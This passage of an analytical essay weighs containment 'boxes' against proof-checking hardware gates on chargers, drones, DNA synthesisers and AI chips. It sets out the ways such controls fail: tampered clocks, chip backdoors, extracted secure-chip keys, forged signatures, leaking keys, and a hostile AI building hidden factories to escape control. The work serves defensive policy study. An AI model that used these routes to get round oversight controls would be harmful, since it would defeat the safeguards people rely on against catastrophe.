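Equal shares work less well for a limit on total power. If the local cables can carry only 300 megawatts for charging, each charger's share is 3 kilowatts, even at night, when perhaps a thousand cars are charging and could all safely use full power. A rule across devices would avoid this waste by letting active chargers use power that idle ones do not need. To enforce it, the system would need up-to-date information about which chargers share a cable, what each is drawing or has reserved, and how much power everything else is using. The devices would also need synchronized clocks.

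Such a system would also need a plan for losing contact with the chargers. If 100,000 gates lost their connection and refused power by default, demand would fall by a gigawatt at once. An AI could then cause the blackout by interrupting the connection. Having each charger reduce its power slowly would be safer. Similarly, refusing every command to a drone is dangerous once it has left the ground.

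Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated the need for rules across devices. They wrote that verification should ensure that systems are safe together as well as separately, and proposed networks of provable contracts. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro added that secure hardware could impose joint limits on several parties. So the chargers are no objection to gates in principle, provided somebody foresees the danger, which becomes difficult as the variety of devices grows. A thousand kinds of device form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and the harmful combinations may involve things that nobody considers dangerous.

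Both sides recommend Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. Tegmark and Omohundro praise its systems approach to safety design. Hatfield-Dodds recommends its opening chapters to support his view that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people around it. He concludes that the proposed methods do not guarantee safety.

### What a box does not have to define

A box that let nothing out would prevent the charger attack even if its builders knew nothing about power grids, but whoever writes the rules for a gate has to say which actions are acceptable.

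The box loses this advantage as soon as its keepers want something useful from it. If they ask the AI for a charging schedule and follow it, they must decide whether the schedule is safe, which is the same question the people writing rules for gates face. The keepers may be worse placed to answer it, because they have to judge a whole plan by inspection, while a good joint rule would apply to every plan automatically. They would have much less to judge if the box allowed only a few yes-or-no answers, but then the AI could not run a grid.

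### Tests that could change minds

Hatfield-Dodds was the sceptic who offered to bet against the unpickable lock. The terms he discussed would make a good model for other tests. The design had to be public and allow at least a thousand different keys, and its makers had to build at least three copies for experts to attack at an open event such as the hacking conference Defcon. Even so, the participants saw that they would have to define picking. One of them asked about a robot arm that takes the key from the owner's pocket. The advocate who had wanted to take the bet later put the chance of winning below 10 per cent, because no suitable physical project had started.

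Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a broader test, in which an adversary with stated abilities tries to push a system into a stated unsafe state. A small grid with a few hundred chargers would suit this test well. Its designers would publish the model, the rules and the proofs, and offer a large prize to anyone who could black out a test building. The prize should be for causing a blackout, because a prize for making a charger exceed 10 kilowatts would test only the rule the designers had already thought of. Attackers could send any commands, including ones written by the best available AI.

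If the grid survived a year of this, sceptics should accept that proofs can prevent at least some physical harms, although the result would not show that a superintelligence's attacks would also fail. If attackers kept causing blackouts with commands that every gate had accepted, even after the designers had revised the rules several times, advocates should expect less from gates on more complicated systems. Testers should record why each attack worked, because a missing rule would support the critics of specifications, while an inaccurate model would support Dickson. A hardware flaw would raise the separate question of whether a machine matches its proof.

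A synthesiser would be harder to test in this way, because nobody could safely invite the public to make a pathogen. The organisers could instead put harmless sequences on the forbidden list and offer a prize to anyone who made the machine produce one. That would test whether the machine blocks the sequences on its list, but not whether biologists have listed the right ones.

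## Whether the proof-checking hardware can itself be trusted

A proof gate is a machine, so it may have flaws that its builders missed. Even if the courier's drone has a sensible rule and an accurate figure for how far it strays in the wind, its gate is useless if a thief can replace the chip that checks the proofs or connect his own computer directly to the motors. The argument from leaks therefore applies to gates, although the attacker is now trying to deceive, alter or bypass a device instead of getting information out of it.

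The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must be sound for the guarantee to hold. A proof checker may be only 300 lines of code, but a gate's trusted base also includes the parts around the checker. People can prove some properties of each part but have to assume or test others.

| Part of the gate | What a proof can establish | What people must assume or test |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | The axioms are consistent |
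| Processor | The circuit design carries out instructions correctly | The factory built that design, and nothing has altered it since |
| Keys | A forger would have to solve a certain mathematical problem | The problem is hard, and nobody has copied the key |
| Sensors and clock | The gate combines the readings correctly | The readings match the world |
| Enclosure | An alarm from a sensor erases the keys | Every way of breaking in sets off a sensor |
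| Link to the actuator | The gate sends exactly the command it checked | Commands have no other route to the actuator |

An attacker can defeat a gate without touching its checker. Suppose a gate allows a valve to release at most 200 litres a day into a water tank. The gate needs a clock to know when a new day begins, and if an AI can move that clock forward a day, the valve will release another 200 litres even though the gate's calculations are correct. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors as an open problem and suggest comparing several, since somebody might hack a single camera. People can also undermine a sound lock by choosing a weak code. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the code preventing unauthorised launches of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years.

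The link to the actuator may be the hardest part to protect. A drone's motor turns when current flows through it, wherever the current comes from. Engineers could build a controller into the motor that accepts commands only from the gate, but the drone's owner could fit an ordinary motor instead. A gate is therefore most secure on a machine whose working parts are difficult to make or replace, such as an advanced AI chip.

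### The assumptions behind a verified kernel

For software, proof can go as far as it does for the operating-system kernel seL4, which has a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists everything the proofs take for granted.

On ARM processors, the list of assumptions includes about 340 lines of low-level assembly code, which people have reviewed by hand, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, nobody must have tampered with it, and other devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. One part of the argument, about how the kernel uses memory, does not start from first principles, and readers "have to trust us" that its list of conditions is complete. The proof that secrets do not leak covers storage inside the kernel but not timing channels of the kind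 Lampson described in 1973.

The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, was correct. This assumption is no longer needed on some processors, because an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output. In principle, people could remove the other software assumptions too, but some assumptions about the physical world would always remain, such as that no cosmic ray will change a number in memory.

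Having to trust only the items on this list is much better than having to trust many thousands of lines of code. It may be nearly as good as a full guarantee against accidents, but an adversary can use the list to find where to attack.

Some attacks on hardware require no physical access. Omohundro gives the example of memory chips in which a program can use neighbouring data in a way that changes data it has no permission to change. He notes that chip companies have long used formal methods, but mainly to show that their digital circuits are logically correct. A full solution would probably need a model of the chip's materials and electromagnetic fields. Until engineers have one, an AI might be able to violate the assumptions a gate depends on by sending it data.

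### Which machine does the proof describe?

Dickson's fifth limitation is that a proof about a design may not hold for the device built from it. Suppose a buyer receives a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make harmful DNA. He can check the proof on a laptop, but that doesn't show that the proof describes the machine he received, because the factory might have made a defective part or added a backdoor. To be certain, he would need the complete designs and would have to take the machine apart down to its smallest pieces. Giving anyone that much access would create new security risks. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical devices would need intensive and continuous inspection.

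Advocates of gates largely accept that the hardware itself could be compromised. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which a tiny component hidden in a chip during manufacture later opens a back door. They propose protected factories, records of where each device has been since it was made, and "Design for Transparency", which means building hardware so that inspectors can reliably detect changes to it. Foresight Institute's *Sudo ML* describes a 2026 project to build chips that let users confirm for themselves that the hardware runs as intended.

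Inspectors could also open a random sample of devices and compare them with a published design. How well this works depends on how many devices an attacker has to alter. If he has altered 10 devices out of 1,000 and inspectors open 100, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If he has altered only one, their chance is 10 per cent. Random inspection is therefore much better at exposing a secret data centre full of altered chips than at finding a single altered synthesiser.

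The device also has to stay sound after it leaves the factory. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest surrounding the gate with sensors for conditions such as temperature, radiation and pressure. If the sensors detect tampering, the gate erases its cryptographic keys, a response called zeroisation. A laboratory machine might also destroy any dangerous material inside it.

Erasing the keys prevents harm only if the actuator cannot work without them. An attacker could also exploit the erasure, for example by setting off the alarms on a hospital's equipment to disable it. Nobody has shown that a set of sensors would detect every physically possible attack, and Tegmark and Omohundro list that proof among their challenge problems.

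Some products already offer strong protection. According to *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical report on securing AI chips, four devices on sale had the highest rating under an American government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly reported breaking them, although researchers had broken an older device from one of the same makers. The makers disclose little about how the defences work. Petrie and Aarne think that governments with enough resources can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

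### A design for AI chips

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which is the nearest thing to a concrete design for a proof gate. It would control the specialised chips that train and run AI. One purpose of the design is to let rival countries keep to an agreement about AI without having to trust each other.

In this design, a small computer called the guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks its work against a set of rules. An interlock routes all data and instructions entering the chip through this processor, so the chip's internal workings do not need to be trusted. A secure enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip, and in the original proposal the memory as well. If somebody breaks in, the enclosure can erase the secrets and permanently disable the chip.

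One possible rule would stop any training run at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Each guarantee processor would log its own chip's operations and attach the log to any data it sent to another chip. The processors would list each chip separately to avoid counting the same work twice. A developer might try to evade the limit by saving the result and starting a "new" run from it, so the interlock could delay unexplained outside data for three months. Reaching ten times the limit would then take ten runs, with nine delays totaling 27 months.

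A set number of authorised parties would have to sign any change to the rules. The design would be public so that chip owners could check it for means of spying on them. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, likewise asks for hardware with no covert channel for surveillance.

This mechanism restricts computation, so it would not stop a synthesiser or drone that somebody controls from an ordinary laptop. It would mostly check logs and signatures, although its processor could presumably run a proof checker too. AI chips suit such a scheme unusually well because only a few companies can make them and developers need them in large numbers.

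Even so, the engineering is difficult. One AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. Air or liquid has to carry this heat out of the enclosure without leaving a way in for tools. Putting many chips in one enclosure makes the design simpler, but if one chip fails, the operator may have to open the enclosure or do without that chip. Encryption also uses computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on the fast links between chips would take about 3 per cent of a leading chip's capacity.

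Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. An essay for IFP, an American think tank, suggests that about $30 million over three years could produce a mature prototype. If companies could add flexHEG parts to existing chips, Petrie and Aarne think deployment might take two to four years. For building it into new chips, they allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become useless for the most advanced AI, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total.

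Backers of such hardware had hoped for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 and large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres. A team started building a demonstration model costing under $5,000 a unit, but never meant it to meet all the security requirements. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated designs of this kind as "requires R&D", the category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for widespread use. On that estimate, if a leading chip company had started work that month, widespread use would have come in late 2031 at the earliest.

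Ansari also points out that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure. Nobody has published a figure for how much passing all the data through it would slow the chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that existing proposals are mostly about keeping chips from unauthorised people and pay much less attention to an AI already running on the chip and working against its owners. A gate meant to restrain a superintelligence has to deal with both threats.

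### What happened to commercial secure chips

Companies already sell processors with protected areas called trusted execution environments. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, these are meant to keep data private and computations correct on machines the user does not control. They can also sign a statement of what software they are running, which a remote customer can check. A network of gates would need much the same ability.

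In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that they had extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems. The attack required physical access to the machine, according to SecurityWeek, but the equipment cost under $1,000 and hobbyists could buy it second-hand. With the stolen keys, the researchers could run AI work on Nvidia chips without protection while the system reported that protection was on.

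The design wrongly assumed that nobody with physical access would attack the hardware. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because the product is not meant to resist physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a server in a guarded building whose operator the customer largely trusts, but it would be a poor one for a proof-checking gate, because the person the gate has to stop may be the one who possesses it.

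These findings are strong evidence against building gates out of today's commercial secure chips alone. They are weaker evidence against flexHEG, because the researchers did not have to get through a tamper-detecting enclosure. A remote AI would also need a human accomplice or a robot to carry out such an attack. But terrorists could do it by following the AI's instructions, and because the attack costs under $1,000, they would be unlikely to need a wealthy government's help.

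### Keys and unproved mathematics

Even a perfect enclosure would not protect a gate if an AI could forge the signatures the gate relies on. A gate can check a complete proof without cryptography, but it needs signatures to verify a rule change or a fresh licence. The biosafety board that approves new DNA sequences would also sign its list.

No digital signature in use is known to be unforgeable. A valid signature is easy to check, so a proof that forging one is always hard would settle the P versus NP question, which remains open. Westerbaan (2023), in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, writes that people design cryptography in the "hope" that breaking it takes a minimum amount of computation. He adds that cryptographers have sometimes been wrong, but that a problem may have no faster solution, in which case even a future AI could not find one.

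Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that AI found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, then dropped HAWK from consideration, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. No working system depended on HAWK, so the discovery did little harm.

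On November 30 Anthropic published further results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattice problems. Anthropic's AI had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than earlier methods, but only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. At the sizes in use, the attack would need more computing than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical.

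The standards therefore hold for now, but the results are a warning for any gate that has to last for decades. The panel said improvements to the attack could change its assessment, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it now had less long-term confidence in structured lattices, the efficient kind that both standards use, and more in unstructured ones.

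Officials advised people to replace older cryptography faster rather than wait for something better. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on December 3 NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the new standards and said it would bring forward the retirement of algorithms that quantum computers could break, although it gave no dates. The National Security Agency had urged more speed the day before. It singled out the keys and signature checks that manufacturers build into hardware, which a proof gate would also contain. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that these "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime".

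The panel recommended designing systems so that people can replace their algorithms quickly. But an AI that can forge a gate's old signature can also sign a false update that installs its own rules. The panel also suggested combining algorithms based on different mathematics, which helps prevent this. A gate could require two signatures on every update, one from ML-DSA and one from SLH-DSA, a standard that the lattice attack does not affect. A forger would then have to break both, and if one failed, the gate's owners could still replace it safely.

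### A small secret in the wrong hands

A gate needs far fewer secrets than a box. Its designers can publish its rule, checker and circuit diagrams. Even the keys it uses to check others' signatures can be public, as long as nobody can replace them. It needs secret keys only to sign its own reports or to communicate privately with an actuator or another gate.

But those secrets are small, so even a slow leak matters. A covert channel that carried one bit an hour would reveal a 256-bit key in less than 11 days. Changing the keys every week would defeat a leak that slow. Giving each gate its own keys would also prevent a thief who had opened one gate from using its key to impersonate the others.

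The gate's main disadvantage is that an attacker may have physical possession of it. The keepers of a box choose the building, the guards and the visitors, so they can keep the hardware away from anyone who might help the AI. An attacker may have a gate in his garage for years, where he can work on it undisturbed, and he can buy several more of the same model to practise on.

### What an attack should cost

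Petrie and Aarne want outside experts to attack the enclosure, the processor and the rules before anyone relies on them. In a convincing test, the attackers would have the full designs, several devices to keep and the best available AI. They would succeed if they made an actuator carry out a forbidden command, or made a gate sign a false report. Destroying the device would not count, although the testers should record how easily someone could disable it. In a separate test, the testers could hide a few altered devices in a large shipment and see whether inspectors found them.

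The most useful result would be the cost of breaking one more device after the attackers had learned how. If that were $1 million, secretly altering 100,000 AI chips would cost $100 billion, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing, so the gate might be strong enough to support a treaty. Ansari argues for this standard, under which hardware must reveal tampering but need not prevent it, as with nuclear inspections. A synthesiser has to meet a stricter standard, because a group that wants to make a virus needs only one machine, and if inspectors discover the tampering a month later, the virus may already have spread.

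## Guarding one box compared with guarding every device

Every device that can do the same harm needs its own gate, however strong the gates are, while a box needs guarding in only one place. A network of gates therefore has a much larger attack surface, meaning many more places where an attacker can try to get in. This seems to favour the box, but a box holds only one AI, and breaking a gate usually gives an attacker much less than breaking a box does.

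The keepers of a single barrier could spend a whole $10 billion budget on one building and its guards. The same budget spread over 10,000 devices is $1 million each. Over 10 million devices it is $1,000 each, about the price of the equipment that defeated commercial secure chips in 2025.

If the box fails, however, the AI can copy itself to other machines and use any device it can hack or pay somebody to operate. If the gate on a delivery drone fails, the AI gains control of only that drone. Some devices are dangerous even if the AI controls only one, since a single DNA synthesiser might be enough to start an epidemic.

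The keepers of a box decide who comes near it, while a gate may belong to the very person it is supposed to stop. On the other hand, a single box requires everyone to trust the organisation that runs it, and no single owner can open all the gates. (People who act for the AI are a danger to both.)

A box is also harder to repair after it fails, because its keepers would have to find every copy of the escaped AI. When somebody breaks one gate, the owners of the others can still correct the flaw if they hear about it in time. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe how this could fail with flexHEG, the proposed gate for AI chips. A state that secretly found a flaw could free a very large number of its own chips, then refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving its rivals bound by the old ones.

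The box's greatest weakness is that it doesn't restrict AIs outside it. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann expect in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that even if the first advanced AI were in an impenetrable box, knowledge of how to build others would spread rapidly and some people would release theirs. Only rules enforced by other systems, such as gates, would then limit what those AIs could do.

### Ten thousand gates

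A simple model shows how these differences combine. Suppose that one box has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given period, and that each of 10,000 gates has a 0.01 per cent chance, independently of the others. Each gate is then a hundred times as reliable as the box. The probability that at least one gate fails is nevertheless

1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.63.

On average one gate fails. The chance that none fails is about 37 per cent, and so is the chance that exactly one fails. The chance of exactly two failures is about 18 per cent, and the chance of three or more is about 8 per cent.

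Putting a gate on every device is much riskier than guarding one box if a single compromised device is enough for a disaster, but much safer if a disaster takes a thousand. If the gates fail independently, the chance that a thousand fail is negligible, whereas a failure of the box exposes all 10,000 devices.

Many real gates would share a design, so their failures would not be independent. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that opens every gate, which makes the gates as likely as the box to fail completely. The chance of losing at least one gate rises only from 63 to 64 per cent, but the average number of failures rises from 1 to about 101, because a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 gates adds 100.

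Finally, suppose that 1 per cent of the devices never received a gate. An attacker can use those 100 devices without breaking anything.

| Devices the attacker needs | One box fails | Independent gates | With a possible shared flaw | With 100 devices ungated as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 63% | 64% | 100% |
| 3 | 1% | 8% | 9% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1% | almost 0 | 1% | 1% |

The result depends mostly on how many devices the attacker needs. If he needs only a few, he can use the ungated ones, however reliable the gates are on the rest. Making every gate ten times as reliable would cut the chance of at least one independent failure from 63 to about 10 per cent, but he would still have the 100 ungated devices. Halving that number would not help either, because 50 are also more than enough. If he needs a thousand, the 100 ungated devices are too few, and the shared flaw accounts for nearly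 all the risk.

The figures for the box are optimistic because they assume that it holds the only dangerous AI. If a hundred laboratories each kept such an AI in the same kind of box, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 63 per cent, the same as for the hundred gatekeepers who took turns guarding one box. If somebody ran such an AI without a box, every figure in the box's column would become 100 per cent. Boxes therefore have a coverage problem too, and it is worse than the one for devices, because a single AI outside a box could reach every unguarded device.

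Using different designs reduces the risk of a shared flaw, but the benefit depends on how they are combined. Suppose each of two designs has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If half the devices use each design, the chance of losing every gate falls to 0.01 per cent, but the chance of losing at least half of them rises to about 2 per cent. If every device has both designs and acts only when they agree, an attacker needs a fatal flaw in both, and the chance of that is 0.01 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar for rival blocs of countries, with each bloc making one of the two processors that check a chip's work. They think it would be tolerable to raise the cost of security from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

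### How many AI chips a census would miss

Coverage, the share of dangerous devices behind working gates, is easiest to study for AI chips because a few companies design most of them. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips supply over 60 per cent of the total computing power.

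Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The other owners include businesses, research laboratories and dozens of smaller cloud companies.

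Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of these chips, based mainly on their makers' records. Governments would recall some chips to add flexHEG parts. Inspectors would visit a random selection of the rest to check that nobody had gathered them into a powerful cluster. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to find nearly all the chips, because a small number of multinational companies own most of them. But they admit that it could not rule out a secret government data centre, since a government might make companies falsify their records.

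Governments would probably exempt the graphics chips in gaming computers, although the best of these are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips. Recalling them all would be impractical, and anyone who bought enough for a large cluster would be easy to notice.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips a census might miss. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected. Trade records provide another clue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of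 server exports to China.

This is a failure of tracking rather than of gates. If the smuggled chips had contained gates, the gates would have kept enforcing their rules in China. Smuggling does more damage to a scheme in which chips only report their activity, because the new owner can withhold the reports. It also matters for the older chips, which have no gates, because inspectors need to know where those chips are to monitor them.

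Even if far fewer than 3 per cent of the chips were missed, they could do a great deal of computing. Suppose an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second while training an AI. Then 100,000 of them, or 0.5 per cent of the world's stock, would take 29 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the limit in the earlier flexHEG example. Somebody would still have to bring the chips together, and many of the Chinese sellers whom journalists found had only dozens each.

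### Waiting for old chips to disappear

New chips would soon outnumber the old ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If every new chip had a gate from a given date and this growth continued, chips without gates would supply about 40 per cent of all computing power after one year, 16 per cent after two and 1 per cent after five. This assumes that nobody throws any chips away. The number of ungated chips would therefore stay the same, and their share would fall only because the total grows.

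Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the rule. Aarne and Petrie mainly want to govern the most advanced AI at any given time. They argue that people with more computing power will stay ahead of people with less, and can use their better AI for defence. This argument is reasonable if the danger comes from being ahead, but weaker if it comes from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a virus, because better software lets the same chips run a more capable AI each year.

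Old chips eventually drop out of use. Epoch AI found that, for five recent designs, the median time from a chip's release to its last use in training one of the largest models was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. A chip too slow for such training can still run an existing AI. The Star's *AI's US$400bil problem* (2025) reports that cloud companies used to assume their chips and servers would last about six years. CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a shorter estimate of one to three years, partly because of heat and electrical stress in constant use. If that is right, most old chips will wear out fairly quickly, but somebody hiding a stockpile could avoid that stress by leaving the chips switched off.

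Software may be able to fix flaws in some older hardware. Some memory chips let a program change data without permission, and Omohundro suggests that AI could rewrite programs so that they provably never access the memory in a harmful pattern. This would protect a computer that ran only rewritten programs, but an attacker could still run a program of his own unless something on the computer refused programs without the proof.

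### Synthesisers before they become dangerous

DNA synthesisers also come from relatively few makers. In April 2026, Rossa counted nine companies and eleven families of benchtop machine, including some still in development (*Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, 2026). NTI (2023), a security organisation, notes that many ways to oversee these machines depend on the makers to check both customers and the sequences they want. Makers could also install gates.

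The timing may be better for fitting gates to DNA machines than to AI chips. IFP describes machines that could make only about 120 letters of DNA at a time. A viral genome of 12,000 letters would need at least a hundred such pieces, and joining them would be very hard. Rossa says that within two to five years, machines may be able to assemble DNA as long as a viral genome. If makers fitted gates to these machines from the start, nobody would own one without a gate, and makers would not have to recall the most dangerous machines.

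Rossa also found that every machine that can make at least 1,500 letters and takes little skill to use depends on proprietary supplies. That gives the makers some control after a sale, since they could stop supplying a machine whose gate had been removed. Existing export controls cover the machines but not the chemicals they use.

However, if one machine is enough for an epidemic, a maker with 1 per cent of the market could undo the work of the other eight by selling machines without gates. A laboratory might also join many short pieces by hand, which is slow and difficult for people now but might not be if a superintelligence gave them instructions.

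### States that stay out

A law requiring gates would cover only the states that agreed to it. A state that never joined, or left later, could make its own devices without gates if it had the factories.

A country would find it hard to make advanced AI chips on its own. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has the whole supply chain within its borders. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough fast memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. A country that made its own chips would start far behind, which would give other countries time to respond. But 1 per cent of the present world stock is 200,000 H100-equivalents, and half of those could reach the 10<sup>26</sup> limit in a month.

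Would two rival powers keep an agreement they had already made? Aarne and Petrie use a simple model in which keeping it is worth 1 to each side and winning an AI race is worth *W*. If either side defects, a race begins, and it ends in catastrophe for both with probability *c*. If there is no catastrophe, the side that defected first wins with probability *p*. Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting if

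*W*(1 − *c*)*p* < 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as *p* is below 0.74. For defection to be worthwhile, the defector would have to be about three times as likely to win as to lose, which seems unlikely if the other side notices quickly. With *W* = 2, the agreement holds only if *p* is below 0.56, so even a small head start would make defection worthwhile unless both sides thought a race was much more dangerous.

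The model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable because, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, most governments would rather lose to human rivals than have AI destroy everyone. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on *p* in the example with *W* = 1.5 falls from 0.74 to about 0.68. Aarne and Petrie also write, incorrectly, that the agreement is stable for any *p* if *c* exceeds 1/*W*. The inequality requires *c* to exceed 1 − 1/*W*. With *W* = 3, the chance of catastrophe must therefore exceed 67 per cent, not 33.

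They also compare chips that only report what they do with chips that enforce a rule, and think an agreement based on reports would probably be more stable. If one side cheats, the other can immediately stop complying, so cheating gains little. If the chips enforce the rule, a side that has secretly learned to unlock them may get ahead while its rival is still trying to unlock its own.

This is a problem for defenders of gates, because the arrangement that rival governments would find easiest to keep is the weaker one against terrorists and superintelligence. Reports work by letting other people punish a violation. Aarne and Petrie admit that the people most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to care about sanctions, and a hostile AI might not care at all.

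The model also leaves out countries that never joined. Such a country may not matter much in a race between great powers if it has only a few thousand old chips, but a single ungated synthesiser there could endanger everyone.

### An AI that builds its own equipment

Even universal agreement would cover only the devices people know about. In the discussion under Dickson's criticism of formal verification, one critic said that if he were a hostile AI, or controlled one, he would build his own infrastructure underground or off the planet. He would need some good robots to start, and self-replicating factories could then make whatever he wanted. He concluded that protecting human infrastructure was "a partial solution at best".

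Omohundro replied that an AI hiding itself was a potentially huge issue. He said he had designs for a safe final state, but they required every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. He thought the period before that would be the most dangerous. Elsewhere in the discussion, he wrote that replacing today's technology might involve "great hardship and loss of life", and that he suspected the big changes would not begin until AI had caused disasters.

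The concession matters because the transition could be long. Ansari cites an estimate that gates for AI chips would not be in widespread use before late 2031, even with an early start. Until then, an AI could buy or steal ordinary equipment and use it to make more. Once it had a complete factory of its own, gates on everyone else's machines would no longer restrict what it could make.

Gates could still make it harder for the AI to get started. It would have to begin with robots and machine tools that it didn't build, and gates on the machines that make chips could keep it from making its own chips. But this works only if the gates are in place before the AI starts.

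Some secret facilities would also be hard to hide. An H100 chip can draw 700 watts, and Epoch AI says a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and nearly all of that would become heat. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for unexplained new buildings in satellite pictures and for changes in the behaviour of AI researchers. But an AI that only needed to keep itself running might manage with far fewer chips, and a small biological laboratory uses little power. Peterson and colleagues point out that the illegal drug trade survives current surveillance despite its size.

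Omohundro proposed an extensive network of sensors that protect privacy. Everybody would have proof that the sensors sent no information unless they detected a situation specified in advance. He thought this might allow treaties that prevent rogue AIs from hiding in the desert, but admitted he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.

Peterson and colleagues had suggested much the same kind of monitoring and gave an early example, an American intelligence programme called Thinthread. It kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to connect them with a serious crime. The government cancelled it shortly before the September 11, 2001 attacks and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections. Even if a proof guarantees what a particular sensor will transmit, a government can still install a different one.

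The sensors would also have to cover every place where the AI could build. If they watched every desert but not the sea floor, the AI could build on the sea floor undetected.

### When many barriers help

Peterson and colleagues make the strongest case for spreading protection across many systems. They distrust any plan that depends on one ruler, including a benevolent AI. They prefer many AIs that serve different people, with none able to dominate, running on computers secure enough to enforce the rules between them. They propose defending against attacks with advanced weapons through a network of monitoring systems that also watch one another and act quickly against any that misbehave. They want the whole network to start everywhere at once, because a side that finished early might attack first. They see "no simple answer" to that danger.

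They also have a realistic view of how secure systems might replace insecure ones, which they compare to protecting a city from earthquakes. Building codes require owners to reinforce unsafe buildings when they renovate for other reasons, not to demolish them all. Over the years the whole city becomes much safer. Personal computers replaced mainframes in a similar way, by first being useful alongside them. Gates could spread like this too, but unlike an earthquake, a superintelligence would look for the devices that still lacked protection.

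Peterson and colleagues expect people to respond to a major cyberattack by spending more on familiar methods that do not work, because unfamiliar ones seem too risky in an emergency. Since a crisis may not speed up the adoption of new methods, markets where a few companies supply everyone are especially valuable. Persuading nine makers of synthesisers to change their designs is much easier than persuading every laboratory.

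Large numbers sometimes help inspectors as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished chips. If 1,000 chips had been altered, inspectors would have about a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them.

Another advantage of many barriers is that when one fails, the owners of the others can be warned. Suppose attackers learn to break a gate and can open 50 a day, while the owners of 10,000 gates can repair 1,000 a day. If the repairs start at once, the attackers open about 480 gates before the rest are repaired. If nobody notices for thirty days, they open about 1,900. It therefore matters a great deal that owners notice quickly and can repair gates remotely.

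Attackers learn from a breach too. Peterson and colleagues cite Stuxnet, sophisticated malware that less skilled attackers were able to reuse once people understood how it worked. The first failure is also much less useful as a warning if it releases a virus.

### Measuring coverage

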